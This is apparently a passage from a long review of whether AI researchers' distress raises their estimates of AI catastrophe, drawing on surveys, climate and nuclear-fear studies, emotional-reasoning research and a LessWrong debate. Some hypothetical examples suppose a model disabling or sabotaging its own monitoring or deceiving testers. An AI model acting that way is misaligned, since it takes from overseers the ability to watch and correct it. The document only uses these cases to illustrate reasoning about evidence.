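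*Beyond Fear and Feelings Toward Technological Singularity* (Coelho, Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 159 Americans about the singularity, the point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and starts to improve itself. Participants who feared it more also tended to expect worse consequences, such as greater loneliness (a correlation of 0.51). The paper's statistical model treats fear as the cause of these expectations. But participants answered all the questions in one sitting, so the correlation could also have arisen because people first expected bad consequences and then became afraid. One of the statements used to measure fear also partly measured belief, since it concerned AI becoming uncontrollable.

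Uğur and Dursun (2025), in *The social anatomy of AI anxiety*, surveyed 1,151 adults and found that people who used AI were slightly more anxious about it than people who did not, by 0.17 to 0.29 standard deviations on three of their scales. Using AI may have shown people something alarming, or people who already feared losing their jobs to AI may have learned to use it sooner. Knowing which is true would be useful because AI researchers use these systems far more than the public does, but the survey questioned each person only once, so it cannot show whether the anxiety or the use came first.

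Knowledge is another possible third factor, since the least concerned experts in Field's survey were also the least familiar with AI safety research. Someone who has spent years reading about how AI could escape human control may have a higher p(doom) and also be more distressed. Researchers who didn't measure how much people had read could mistake this correlation for an effect of mood.

### An evening at Harvard

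At least one study has measured people's estimates before and after they heard arguments about AI risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Greg Kestin and Nate Soares, covers a talk at Harvard University on 11 March 2026. Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for about 13 minutes that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, as he also does in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions at the end.

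Of the roughly 180 people present, 89 answered the same anonymous questions before and after. Their mean estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar catastrophe, if AI companies proceeded largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Most people (54) gave the same answer both times, while 29 gave a higher one and six gave a lower one.

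| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Gave a higher estimate | Gave a lower estimate | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Arguments would produce this pattern, because they should most affect people who have not heard them before. But fear might produce it too, if the talk frightened newcomers most, and nobody measured the audience's mood. The size of the change does not rule out fear either, because Johnson and Tversky's sad stories had a slightly larger effect. The rise from 50.5% to 56.9% multiplies the odds by about 1.3.

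The audience's confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and people whose estimates went up tended to become more confident. Frightened people usually feel less certain about what will happen, so this fits persuasion better than fear. The evidence is weak, though, because someone can be both persuaded and frightened.

The study also had no comparison group. Some people may have raised their estimates because they thought the organisers hoped they would, and Soares was studying the effect of his own talk. Still, the results show that estimates can change within about an hour without any personal misfortune or long period of low mood. They don't show whether the people who changed their minds became distressed afterwards.

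### When the news came first

Some people who expect advanced AI soon have said that what they learned caused their distress. One person in the effective altruism community, a movement that tries to do good as efficiently as possible, felt low for a couple of months after AI progressed faster than they had expected. A parent in the same community cried after reading a detailed scenario of how the next few years might go. She was most upset by the thought that her son might not live to adulthood. Bengio also recalled that ChatGPT first impressed him and that he then needed months to adjust.

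These accounts support the view that estimates cause distress, and the order of events is more informative than a correlation. But people can be wrong about why they feel low, and dramatic news is easier to remember than months of slowly worsening sleep. Someone who was already becoming depressed might also have found the same news much more alarming than a healthy colleague would.

A high p(doom) does not always cause distress, either. The same parent has a friend who thinks doom is highly probable but stays calm by deliberately assuming that humanity will win. Another parent, who lectures on global catastrophes, was anxious when he was younger and learned to stop worrying, but he still considers the risk to his young son unacceptably high. If his memory is right, his mood improved much more than his view of the future did, which is hard to explain if distress made the risk seem high.

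Distress can also be out of proportion to the probability, as with the fear of flying. The first parent was badly shaken when a friend's spouse was diagnosed with an illness with a 1% chance of being fatal, although she thought AI might well be more likely than that to kill everyone. So even if estimates do cause distress, a researcher with a p(doom) of 40% may be no more distressed than one with 10%.

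### Climate worry over time

Nobody appears to have tracked AI researchers' moods and estimates over several years, but psychologists have done similar research on climate change. Climate change is also a global threat that experts warn about and individuals can do little to stop. However, people can already see some of its effects, whereas they have to imagine extinction by AI.

Many studies have found that people who worry more about climate change have worse mental health. A scoping review of research on children and young adults identified 25 such studies. It also notes that fear of a real threat can be appropriate, whereas the gloomy expectations typical of depression and anxiety disorders are usually unrealistic. Most research in this area questions people only once, so it doesn't establish whether worry worsens mental health or poor mental health increases worry.

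*Disentangling Climate Worry and Psychological Distress* (Helminen, Jokela and Elovainio, 2026) uses answers that 34,318 people in the United Kingdom gave in 2012–2014 and again in 2018–2020. Participants answered 12 questions about distress, such as whether they had lost sleep or felt worthless. They also said whether they thought it was too late to do anything about climate change, whether their own actions contributed to it, and whether it would affect people in the UK within 30 years.

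Earlier distress predicted later beliefs, and earlier beliefs predicted later distress, but both links were very weak. Symptoms of distress explained 0.1% to 0.5% of the variation in each belief measured about six years later, and beliefs explained less than 0.1% of the variation in each later symptom. The strongest link was between feeling worthless and later thinking it was too late to act, with a standardised coefficient of 0.066. If feeling worthless had the same link to p(doom), and AI researchers' log-odds have a standard deviation of about 2, a researcher who felt one standard deviation more worthless than average would later estimate 5.7% instead of 5%.

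Different kinds of distress also went with opposite beliefs. People who had felt worthless later became more fatalistic about climate change but were slightly less likely to think it would affect the UK within 30 years. People who had felt under strain were more likely to expect effects in the UK and less likely to think it was too late. This fits the idea that hopelessness mainly changes what people think action can achieve. A single distress score for all 12 symptoms would have partly hidden these differences.

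The effects of beliefs on later distress were mixed as well. People who thought their own actions contributed to climate change went on to lose slightly more sleep, while those who thought it was too late to act went on to feel slightly less strain, perhaps because believing that nothing can be done is a relief. Beliefs about climate change were also more clearly associated with later distress among people who thought that citizens can influence politics, though Helminen and colleagues did not test whether this difference could be due to chance. If AI is similar, a high p(doom) may be hardest on people who think they can do something about it, which would include many safety researchers.

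Vergunst, Prentice and colleagues (2023), in *Association of youth climate worry with current and past mental health symptoms*, studied 1,325 Canadians whose mental health had been assessed at ages 15 and 17. Those who had been more anxious as teenagers were more worried about climate change at 23. This would be expected if distress comes first, but also if some people are simply more anxious than others throughout their lives.

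In *Does concern regarding climate change impact subsequent mental health?*, Major-Smith, Halstead and Major-Smith (2025) tested the opposite direction with people born around Bristol in the early 1990s. At about age 30, 41% of participants said they were "very concerned" about the impact of climate change. One to two years later, participants answered questionnaires about depression, anxiety and well-being. On a depression scale from 0 to 30, the very concerned averaged 8.6 and those with little or no concern averaged 8.3. After the researchers adjusted for earlier mental health, personality, income and other differences, concern had almost no effect on any of these measures.

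The study had 5,146 participants, but only about 420 had answered every question the analysis needed, so the researchers estimated the missing answers statistically. They could reliably detect only effects of about a quarter of a standard deviation or more. They warn that mild concern may be harmless even if severe climate anxiety is not. They also cite a study of 11 European countries in which worry about climate change was followed by slightly more anxiety but not by more depression. Worrying about a global danger does not seem to make most people ill, though researchers who think about one all day at work could be an exception.

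### Fear of nuclear war

During the Cold War, psychologists asked the same questions about nuclear weapons. Studies in the 1980s found that fear of war was common among teenagers, especially girls. Some researchers linked this fear to psychological distress, while others argued that it went with good mental health, perhaps because engaged and thoughtful teenagers paid more attention to the news. Poikolainen, Aalto-Setälä and colleagues (2004) wrote in *Fear of nuclear war increases the risk of common mental disorders* that nobody had published a study that followed the same young people over time.

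Their own study began in Finland in the weeks before the Gulf War of January 1991. Students at ten high schools reported how often they had feared nuclear war in the past four weeks. More than a quarter of the girls and about one in seven of the boys had feared it at least once a week. Five years later, 626 of the students completed a questionnaire that screens for common mental disorders such as depression and anxiety. The researchers had excluded anyone who had already used mental health services by 1991.

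Of those who had feared nuclear war every week, 42% scored high enough to suggest a disorder, compared with 24% of those who had never feared it. After adjustment for other risk factors, weekly fear was still associated with about twice the odds of such a score. A general tendency to be anxious was a stronger predictor, as the most anxious group had about 4.5 times the odds of the least anxious group.

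The study shows that one kind of distress predicted another. It does not directly test whether expecting a catastrophe causes distress, because the students reported how often they felt afraid, not how likely they thought a war was. The researchers also used the screening questionnaire only at the end, so some students may have had undetected problems from the start. Poikolainen and colleagues accept that the fear could have caused later illness or been an early sign of vulnerability to it.

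Hajek, Kretzler and König (2022), in *Fear of war and mental health in Germany*, found a similar connection among 3,091 German adults in March 2022, a few weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. People who were more afraid of nuclear war were more likely to have symptoms of depression (odds ratio 1.22), and the figure for conventional war was almost the same (1.25). If the distress had come from expecting the end of civilisation, fear of nuclear war should have had the stronger connection. The similar figures fit better with anxious people being more afraid of whatever is in the news, though Germans may also have thought a conventional war more likely.

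In *People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons*, Kause, Fischer and colleagues (2026) collected 256 articles published since the end of the Cold War and found mostly scattered, one-off studies. They treat the perceived likelihood of nuclear war as a belief and worry about it as a feeling.

### Studies that could settle the direction

The most practical way to find out whether distress or high estimates come first would be to ask the same AI researchers about their mood, workload and p(doom) every month for a year or two. Helminen and colleagues explain that it takes at least three rounds of questions to separate changes within a person from lasting differences between people.

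Suppose Anna usually rates her distress at 3 out of 10 and has a p(doom) of 10%, while Ben usually rates his at 7 and has a p(doom) of 30%. If these numbers never change, distress and p(doom) are connected only through the difference between Anna and Ben, which a trait such as neuroticism could explain. Months when Anna's distress is higher than usual are more informative. If her distress rises to 6 in March and her p(doom) rises to 15% in April, and the same happens to many others, distress probably raises estimates. If p(doom) usually rises first and distress follows, estimates probably cause distress.

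Even then, the order could be misleading. Anna might read an alarming safety report in January, feel anxious immediately and not reconsider her p(doom) until March. Her mood would have changed first, but the report would have caused both changes. The survey should therefore ask what people have recently read and whether they have rethought their estimate since the last round. It should also follow people outside AI safety, including students who have not yet chosen a career, to see whether those who later join the field were already anxious.

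Experiments would give stronger evidence because chance would decide who gets treated. Researchers running trials of depression treatments could ask participants for their p(doom) before and after. If distress raises estimates, treated patients' estimates should fall compared with those of patients still waiting for treatment. If estimates cause distress, treatment could make patients feel better without changing their p(doom).

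Cognitive behavioural therapy teaches patients to question their gloomy predictions, so it could lower their p(doom) by changing how they reason, even if their mood stayed the same. Antidepressants do not teach this, so a trial that included both treatments would be more informative. If we again assume that log-odds have a standard deviation of 2, and that answers before and after treatment correlate at 0.8, the trial would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as that of Johnson and Tversky's stories. Most patients have probably never thought about p(doom), so the trial would ideally recruit people who work in AI.

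An experimenter could test the opposite direction by repeating the Harvard event with a lottery for seats. Half the applicants would attend this month and half next month, and everyone would report their mood and p(doom) the day before the first talk, the day after it and three weeks later. If the first group's estimates rose immediately but their mood worsened only over the following weeks, that would be good evidence that estimates cause distress. A second version, with a speaker who argues that the risk is low, could show whether lower estimates make people feel better.

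## When fear of AI counts as evidence

Fear of AI may result from a high p(doom), but some people also treat it as a reason for one. A researcher who lies awake thinking about escaped models may feel that so strong a fear must be a response to something real. Spelled out, her argument has four steps:

1. Emotions respond to features of a situation, as fear responds to danger.
2. Some emotional responses are reliable, meaning that they are more common when the feature is present than when it is absent.
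3. Fear of AI is one of the reliable ones.
4. Fear of AI is therefore evidence that AI is dangerous.

Most people would agree that emotions respond to situations and that some do so reliably. For example, a walker who freezes at the sight of a snake is often right to do so. It is harder to say whether fear of AI is equally reliable, and whether it adds any evidence beyond the arguments and test results that caused it.

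### Fear as a perception of danger

Many philosophers compare emotions to perceptions. *Emotional Insight* (2016), Michael Brady's summary of his book of that name, illustrates the comparison with a bull in a farmer's field. On this view, a walker who feels afraid of the bull has sufficient reason to believe she is in danger, just as a driver who sees a car in the outside lane has sufficient reason to believe a car is there. Other information can override such a reason. Monteleone, in a review also titled *Emotional Insight*, gives the example of hearing a B-flat, which is a reason to believe someone is playing one unless the listener's hearing is damaged. Similarly, a researcher who has drunk six cups of coffee should trust his fear of AI less.

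Philosophers call an emotion fitting when its object really has the quality the emotion responds to. Fear fits dangerous things, and Blatter (2025), in *A Paradox of Past-Directed Fear*, takes danger to be a probability of harm to something of value. That probability could be small, and Fritz's *Fitting Anxiety and Prudent Anxiety* points out that an enormous number of outcomes are both bad and possible. Fear of extinction could be fitting at a p(doom) of 1% as well as at 20%, so a researcher who proved that her fear was fitting still wouldn't know which number to give. She could also decide to feel less fear than would be fitting for the sake of her health, without changing her estimate.

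Sabine Roeser, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, has applied to technology the idea that emotions can be a source of knowledge. In *Moral Emotions as Guide to Acceptable Risk*, she objects to experts who dismiss a worried public as irrational. She cites research by Paul Slovic in which ordinary people estimated the yearly deaths from various technologies about as well as experts did, but disagreed with them about how risky the technologies were. The experts equated risk with deaths, while the public also cared about things like whether people had accepted the risk voluntarily and whether those who bore it shared the benefits. Roeser thinks emotions such as indignation and compassion help people notice these moral questions.

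On Roeser's account, someone who is indignant that a few AI companies are endangering billions of people without their consent may have understood something important, whether the danger is 1% or 20%. But that insight would concern whether the risk is acceptable, not how large it is. *Emotions, Risk, and Responsibility*, which she co-wrote, similarly argues that assessing the scientific aspects of a risk requires quantitative information, while assessing the ethical aspects should also involve emotions. Roeser finds fear harder to defend than compassion, because it may come from false information or a phobia. She thinks fear can sometimes alert people to a real danger, but she wants data to correct emotions that are mistaken about the facts.

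### A likelihood ratio for fear

The argument from fear is easier to assess with numbers. A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable an observation is if a claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying the claim's original odds by this ratio gives its odds given the observation.

Suppose a researcher's p(doom) is 10% before she takes her fear into account. She thinks she would feel this afraid with a probability of 0.8 if AI were going to cause a catastrophe and 0.4 if it were not. The likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.4 = 2. Her odds double from 1/9 to 2/9, so her p(doom) rises to about 18%. If she would be afraid with a probability of 0.8 either way, the ratio is 1 and her estimate stays at 10%.

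The table applies the same calculation to people with different temperaments. The probabilities are invented.

| Person | Chance of fear if catastrophe is coming | Chance of fear if it is not | Likelihood ratio | A p(doom) of 10% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds fairly well to danger | 80% | 40% | 2 | 18% |
| Worries about almost everything | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 10.5% |
| Is rarely afraid of anything | 30% | 5% | 6 | 40% |

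People who worry easily may fear AI the most, but their fear is the weakest evidence of danger, because they would probably feel it even if AI were safe. To judge how much weight to give their own fear, people have to ask how often they have been this afraid of things that turned out to be harmless.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Even a reliable fear can duplicate evidence that has already been counted. Suppose a researcher reads that a model has disabled its own monitoring, judges that this triples the odds of catastrophe, and raises her p(doom) from 10% to 25%. The report also frightens her. If she doubles the odds again because she is afraid, reaching 40%, she counts the report twice. Her fear is further evidence of catastrophe only if, given the report, she would be more likely to feel it when a catastrophe is coming than when one is not. If the report alone explains her fear,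 those two probabilities are equal, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and her estimate should stay at 25%.

Brady makes a similar point without the arithmetic. He argues that fear is never a sufficient reason by itself to believe in danger, though it can temporarily stand in for one. Monteleone uses a lion as an example. A frightened person may at first treat his fear as a reason to believe the lion is dangerous. Once he has noticed its claws and teeth, they justify the belief, and his fear adds no further support.

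Brady thinks fear is valuable mainly because it holds people's attention and makes them look for reasons. A researcher who feels uneasy about a safety test should re-examine the test and let what she finds change her estimate. But Brady admits that people in this state tend to look for reasons that confirm what they already feel. Monteleone goes further and doubts that understanding is the goal of emotions at all. His example is a dangerous driver who shifts the blame by getting angry at someone who honks at him. A frightened researcher may likewise search a transcript for signs of deception and skip the passages where the model behaved well.

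A researcher's fear can still add information if she has noticed more than she can put into words. After reading thousands of transcripts, she might feel uneasy about one model because its answers differ subtly from those of earlier models. Her estimate wouldn't yet account for that difference, so her unease would be new evidence. This is the strongest argument for trusting a feeling, but it applies only to people with a lot of relevant experience. Someone whose fear began with an essay can usually say which arguments frightened him, and he should count those arguments instead of the fear.

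### Fear and the size of a risk

Fear can help someone choose between a low and a high p(doom) only if it depends on how likely the catastrophe is. Sunstein (2002), in *Probability Neglect*, argues that strong fear often depends very little on probability. His main evidence is an experiment by Rottenstreich and Hsee, in which people would pay a median of $1 to avoid a 1% chance of a $20 penalty and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. The probability made much less difference when the risk was a painful electric shock.

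Suppose a researcher thinks that a perfectly informed judge would put p(doom) at either 1% or 20%, and finds both equally plausible. Her estimate is therefore 10.5%. If she would feel fear with a probability of 0.8 in the 20% case but only 0.1 in the 1% case, being afraid should raise her estimate to about 18%. If the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.75, because the thought of extinction frightens her almost regardless of how likely it is, her estimate should rise only to 10.8%.

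However, the experiment measured hypothetical payments, and people may feel more fear at 99% than at 1% without offering much more money. Fear also isn't the only cause of insensitivity to probability. Sunstein cites a study in which people would pay about the same to insure against a risk of one in 100,000 as against one in 10 million. A calm researcher may also have trouble distinguishing small probabilities of extinction, so ignoring her feelings would not by itself make her estimate precise.

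### Where reliable fear comes from

A fear could be reliable because humans evolved it or because a person learned it from experience. Evolution seems unlikely to have given us reliable judgments about AI. In Monteleone's account of Brady's theory, people's first, automatic fear responses come from mechanisms that evolved to react quickly to a small range of objects. Advanced AI could hardly have been among those objects.

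Instincts that evolved for other purposes may make people afraid of AI. Hanson (2023), in *What are reasonable AI fears?*, attributes much of the fear to prejudice against metal minds and a general fear of change, made worse by ignorance of what future AI will be like. Two of the speakers covered in *Why They Disagree* (2025) say that fiction and culture have conditioned people to fear AI. If these explanations are right, many people would be afraid even if AI were perfectly safe. Their fear would then be weaker evidence of danger, with a likelihood ratio closer to 1, but it would not be evidence of safety.

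Learned fear can be more accurate, as research by the neuropsychologist Antonio Damasio suggests. *Uncertainty, Risk and Moral Emotions*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, describes his work on people who had lost their emotions through brain damage but kept their intelligence. In a gambling task, they took huge risks that other people would find unacceptable. Defenders of emotion often cite this as proof that feelings help people make sensible decisions about risk.

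But players of that game see immediately whether each card has won or lost them money, and their unease about a bad deck comes from those losses. AI researchers get no such feedback on catastrophes, only on smaller events. An engineer who has a bad feeling about a model can run more tests and find out within a week whether it misbehaves, so over the years she may develop a good instinct for misbehaving models. No one knows whether that instinct also works for human extinction, because extinction would depend on many things she has never observed, including how governments respond and how well people can recover from a disaster.

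### "If I feel anxious, there must be danger"

Psychologists use the term emotional reasoning, or ex-consequentia reasoning, for inferring danger from the feeling of fear. Lommen, Engelhard and Arntz (2015), in *Omdat het zo voelt* ("Because it feels that way"), compare it to concluding that anything with a tail must be a dog because dogs have tails. Danger makes people anxious, but so do other things. The comparison also illustrates the likelihood ratio. A tail makes it only slightly more likely that an unseen animal is a dog, because most other animals have tails too.

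In 1995 Arntz, Rauner and van den Hout tested whether anxious patients treat their fear as evidence of danger. Gangemi, Dahò and Mancini (2021), in *Emotional Reasoning and Psychopathology*, describe one of the stories used in the study, in which "you" are in a crowded lift. In its four endings, the lift either got stuck and passengers fainted, or it did not, and "you" either became very anxious or smiled because an attractive acquaintance had fallen into your arms. Participants then rated how dangerous the situation was.

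People without an anxiety disorder based their danger ratings mainly on whether the lift was stuck. Patients with anxiety disorders also gave higher ratings when the story said they felt anxious, even if the story was unrelated to their own disorder. If the same is true of AI, a researcher with a fear of spiders or social situations could be more inclined than others to treat her anxiety about AI as a sign of danger.

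Paredes-Mealla, Martínez-Borba and colleagues (2022), in *Is there evidence that emotional reasoning processing underlies emotional disorders in adults?*, found nine articles on emotional reasoning. In one, 15 veterans with post-traumatic stress disorder inferred danger from anxiety, while 15 veterans without it did not. Two others found that people who were very afraid of contamination or vomiting were especially likely to infer a risk of illness from feelings such as disgust. Studies of depression found no clear difference between depressed people and others, so emotional reasoning seems more closely linked to anxiety than to depression.

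Healthy people may also infer danger from their own anxiety. In the contamination and vomiting studies, even participants with little fear gave higher danger ratings when a story mentioned an emotional reaction. Gangemi and colleagues also cite a later study in which a healthy comparison group reasoned from anxiety to danger, contrary to the 1995 result. AI researchers therefore can't assume they are immune because they have no anxiety disorder.

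The evidence has serious limits. Many of the studies used students or small samples, a few research groups ran most of them, and all the participants judged imaginary situations. It's also unclear how much of the inference is a mistake. Someone who reads "Suddenly you become very anxious" might reasonably suspect that the character has noticed something wrong with the lift. The stories have no true level of danger to check the ratings against, so the studies can show that patients give more weight to anxiety than other people do, but not exactly how much weight it deserves.

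The reasoning becomes clearly wrong when people count the same anxiety as evidence repeatedly. *The fallacy of ex-consequentia reasoning* describes a vicious circle in which fear seems to confirm thoughts of impending doom, which then cause more distress. Suppose a researcher doubles her estimated odds of catastrophe each time she notices she is still afraid. Her estimate rises from 10% to 18%, then 31%, then 47%, though she has learned nothing about AI.

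Feedback can weaken the habit of inferring danger from anxiety. In a training experiment that Paredes-Mealla and colleagues review, 58 people with a fear of spiders imagined 60 situations and completed a sentence about how each one ended. For half of the participants, the computer marked answers as correct when they matched the objective facts, whatever the character in the situation felt. Their tendency to infer danger from anxiety fell by about 13 points on a 100-point scale, while the other group's did not change. The trained group also judged a spider less dangerous, though they were no more willing to approach it. An AI researcher can't get this kind of feedback on her fear of extinction, so she is unlikely to unlearn a mistaken fear in the same way.

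### The fear of insiders

Other people's fear can be better evidence than one's own. Suppose a safety tester watches a model sabotage its monitoring in a confidential experiment, raises her p(doom) and becomes frightened. She learns nothing new from her fear, because she saw the experiment. But her brother, who doesn't know about it, can infer from her fear that she has probably seen something alarming. If the company later publishes the experiment, he should judge the result and stop counting her fear as separate evidence.

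People seem to distinguish between sources of fear. Elsey and Kindt (2021), in *Knowing when to trust your gut*, asked participants about characters in stories involving heights and spiders. Both fearful and non-fearful participants were more likely to agree that a character should listen to their own intuitive thoughts and feelings if the character was an expert than if the character was fearful. The result shows whom people trust, but not whether experts' fears are accurate.

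Roeser cites a 2007 survey that found scientists were more concerned than the public about some risks of nanotechnology, the engineering of extremely small materials and devices. She attributes their fears to a rational understanding of the risks, which is plausible because they knew more about the subject. But the comparison alone doesn't show that their level of worry was right, since specialists may overestimate the importance of problems they think about every day.

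The fear that Coxon described to the BBC among AI company staff is more informative if they would not have been afraid without a good reason. Roeser notes that experts' enthusiasm for their technology and their concerns about funding and prestige can bias them. These pressures should make AI researchers less afraid, so fear in someone who loves the work and earns a lot from it is stronger evidence than fear in someone who already opposed AI. The evidence is weaker if the laboratories mainly hire people who were already worried about AI.

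Outsiders also need to know whether the insiders became afraid independently. Suppose learning that one insider is afraid doubles an outsider's odds of catastrophe. If five insiders are afraid because of five separate discoveries, and each fear is independent evidence, the odds rise by a factor of 2⁵ = 32, and a p(doom) of 10% becomes 78%. If all five read the same memo, their fears together may only double the odds, raising p(doom) from 10% to 18%. If the memo only repeated an argument that the outsider had already considered, his estimate should not change.

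Frightened insiders may be more likely than calm ones to resign or talk to journalists. If 20 of 1,000 employees are terrified and the rest are calm, an outsider could still hear only from the 20. Before he raises his p(doom), he should ask how many insiders feel no fear. If an insider says she is terrified and gives a p(doom) of 50%, he should not count these as two separate pieces of evidence, because both probably reflect the same knowledge.

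### When a person feels no fear

If fear is evidence of danger, its absence must be evidence of safety, so anyone who argues on this basis that frightened people should raise their estimates has to accept that calm people should lower theirs. For example, a researcher might have an 80% chance of feeling fear if a catastrophe were coming and a 40% chance if it were not. Her chances of feeling calm would then be 20% and 60%, which gives calm a likelihood ratio of one third. If she examines the evidence and feels no fear, her p(doom) should fall from 10% to about 3.6%.

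That seems too generous to calm people, because serious dangers often don't frighten anyone. Loewenstein and colleagues argue that fear depends partly on how immediate a risk is, even when immediacy doesn't change how people assess the risk intellectually. Roeser cites several studies in which people showed little sense of urgency about climate change. Sunstein describes a study in which participants learned that the chance of dying in a car accident was 0.00000025 per trip, and 90% said they would not wear a seat belt. Over 50,000 trips, that chance adds up to more than 1%.

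If abstract threats rarely frighten people, calm is weak evidence of safety, but fear can still be worth taking seriously. Suppose the researcher would feel fear with probability 0.1 if a catastrophe were coming and 0.05 if it were not. Fear would then double her odds of catastrophe, while calm would lower her p(doom) only from 10% to about 9.5%.

One contributor to an online forum about AI risk worried that their lack of strong emotion might mean they did not really believe in the danger. To find out, they tried to picture the catastrophe, and felt something closer to calm sadness than to panic. Their belief may still have been sincere, since a person can expect a disaster without feeling that it is about to happen.

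Calm about AI is more informative in someone who usually fears distant threats. If a researcher dreads pandemics and nuclear war but feels no fear after studying AI for a year, she may have found good reasons for reassurance that she cannot yet explain. A colleague who has never feared a distant threat learns almost nothing from his calm. The calm of people who work with advanced models every day doesn't necessarily mean that the models are safe either, because people can get used to a danger that has not yet harmed them.

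## When a psychological explanation undermines an estimate

Critics of high p(doom) estimates often discount them because they think a feeling produced them, as happens when someone raises her estimate because she treats her fear as evidence. This is a debunking argument, meaning an argument that a belief is unjustified because its cause has nothing to do with its truth. A former AI pessimist wrote the most developed version aimed at AI pessimists.

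### Old pain and new fears

Valentine writes on LessWrong, an internet forum where people have discussed AI risk for about two decades. In 2012 he co-founded an organisation that ran workshops on clear thinking. He says in his forum profile that he realised in 2020 that he had been using fear of the end of the world "like an addictive drug".

In 2022 Valentine published an essay that extended this experience to other people. It describes someone with an inner pain too unpleasant to face. Thinking hard about an outside threat distracts them from the pain, so they keep thinking about the threat, and whenever they notice the pain they take it for a reaction to AI. Valentine allowed that the arguments that AI is dangerous might be perfectly correct. But he claimed that people whose bodies are on emergency alert are misperceiving reality, unless their survival depends on what they do in the next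 few minutes.

One reader answered with the example of a prisoner who will die of thirst in a few days unless he finds the five-digit code to the door. Trying all 100,000 codes at one per second would take almost 28 hours, so no single minute matters much, yet he is in real danger. Another reader replied that panic would still not help him find the code. Both have a point, since fear can be justified by a danger and also make it harder to escape.

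Valentine's *Consider chilling out in 2028* (2025) is more tentative and suggests where the pain might come from. Suppose nobody holds a crying baby. The baby is too young to have any concept of a mother or of time, so it can't remember this as an event, and the distress instead affects how the whole world looks to it as an adult. The adult then "cries" by describing how horrifying things are. Friends who agree that AI is terrifying make the adult feel heard but not comforted, so the descriptions become more horrifying. If many such people talk mainly to each other, their sense of danger can keep growing without new evidence. A friend of Valentine's compared this to a Shepard tone, a repeating sound that seems to rise forever.

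Valentine says he isn't sure that this is happening, and he isn't attached to the details. When readers pressed him, he guessed that people exaggerate the danger but don't invent it, and he put the chance that AI risk is all projection close to zero, so his claim is about how much feelings add to estimates. He also thinks that frightening predictions spread more easily than dull ones. That could mislead readers even if every author were calm and careful, because they would mostly see the frightening forecasts.

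### The proposed check in 2028

Valentine proposed that if the situation in January 2028 feels much as it did in June 2025, people on the forum should pause and ask whether distress is driving their focus on doom. He chose the date because people would know by then how much of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very rapid AI progress, had come true.

Several readers thought this was the wrong date. One said most people he knew with short timelines expected the decisive developments between about 2032 and 2037, so an uneventful 2028 would contradict few of their predictions. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, replied that his estimate was now 50% by the end of 2028. Another reader said if AI had produced no groundbreaking scientific paper by 2027, their probability that current methods would lead to superintelligence would fall only from about 80% to 70%.

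A delay would also reveal little about the danger itself. Someone who expected superhuman AI in 2027 and didn't get it should expect it later, but she has learned almost nothing about whether people could control it. A missed date wouldn't show that distress caused the mistake either, because calm people also misjudge how fast technology will develop.

Valentine conceded that he had chosen the date on mistaken assumptions. But he asked what anyone could observe by that date that would reveal a shared emotional distortion, and said he becomes suspicious of views that can't be tested for a decade. That is a fair demand, though his own theory is also hard to test. He admits that if he is wrong, that might be hard to prove, and that people who are confident in their reasoning could sensibly ignore his idea as a "hard-to-falsify distraction".

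Readers suggested tests that could start immediately. One pointed out that predicting when AI will arrive is exciting but matters less for strategy, while research into the inner workings of models is useful but stirs few emotions. People driven by feeling should therefore spend too much time on dates, and this reader's impression was that most people in AI safety do. But nobody has counted, and people may discuss dates for other reasons, such as planning their careers. Another reader proposed giving people a standard mood questionnaire and checking whether those who took up a health practice felt better and also became less likely to believe in the danger. This resembles the treatment trials that could show whether distress raises estimates.

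### Objections from readers

Some readers said the theory didn't describe them. One reader of the 2022 essay had no such inner experience and still thought AI was likely to wipe out humanity, and another agreed. In 2025 a reader who found catastrophe before 2030 plausible reported no particular fear, only a tendency to relax until the next big announcement from an AI company. Conversely, one person who claimed to be grimmer and more traumatised than most people on the forum expected advanced AI much later than most of them did, and another with a lifelong anxiety disorder wasn't very worried about AI.

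These replies show that people can report either a high estimate or dread without reporting the other. They don't refute Valentine, because he thinks the pain is hidden from the person who has it, and because commenters are not a random sample. But if his theory fits both calm and terrified readers, neither group is evidence for it.

A reader whom the 2022 essay did describe is more informative. They recognised their former self in it, thought the advice would have helped them, and still believed that AI might kill everyone. If the feeling had sustained the belief, the belief should have weakened once the feeling did. But this is only one person, and people can keep repeating an estimate long after the mood in which they formed it has passed.

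Critics also complained that the theory could be used to dismiss any concern. One said it could equally be used against supporting a baseball team, since it treats enthusiasm as an addiction and any objection as a symptom. Another remembered people saying early in the Covid pandemic that others had panicked before and been wrong. Valentine's parents had drawn the opposite lesson from false alarms about unbreathable air, population collapse and the end of the Mayan calendar.

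A history of false alarms is a good reason to start with a lower estimate, and it doesn't depend on explaining the forecasters' psychology. But the history is biased, because if a prediction of human extinction had been correct, nobody would be alive to remember it.

Others thought that one hidden cause could not explain the views of so many researchers. One commenter asked why a childhood trauma would distort accomplished scientists' judgment about AI but not about questions where others could check their answers. Valentine suggests that LessWrong attracts people with a particular history, which could help explain unusually high estimates on the forum. But it poorly explains the 5% median in AI Impacts' survey, which was the same among respondents who had hardly thought about superhuman AI.

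Readers also proposed other emotional causes, such as a longing for community or the appeal of belonging to an enlightened few, and Valentine accepted that several could operate at once. If several different feelings could each have produced the same belief, showing that trauma could have produced it is weak evidence that it did.

### Public moods and hidden motives

Some writers attribute AI dread to the mood of a whole society. *Every Day Feels Like a Funeral* (Torres, 2026) describes an "existential mood", a public mood that arises from people's assumptions about questions such as whether humanity can go extinct, how likely that is and how soon it could happen. According to Torres, for most of Western history almost everyone in the West believed that humanity was indestructible. In the early 1850s physicists discovered the second law of thermodynamics and realised that the Earth would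 one day become uninhabitable. A sense of inevitable doom spread among intellectuals, and H. G. Wells brought it to a wider public in *The Time Machine*.

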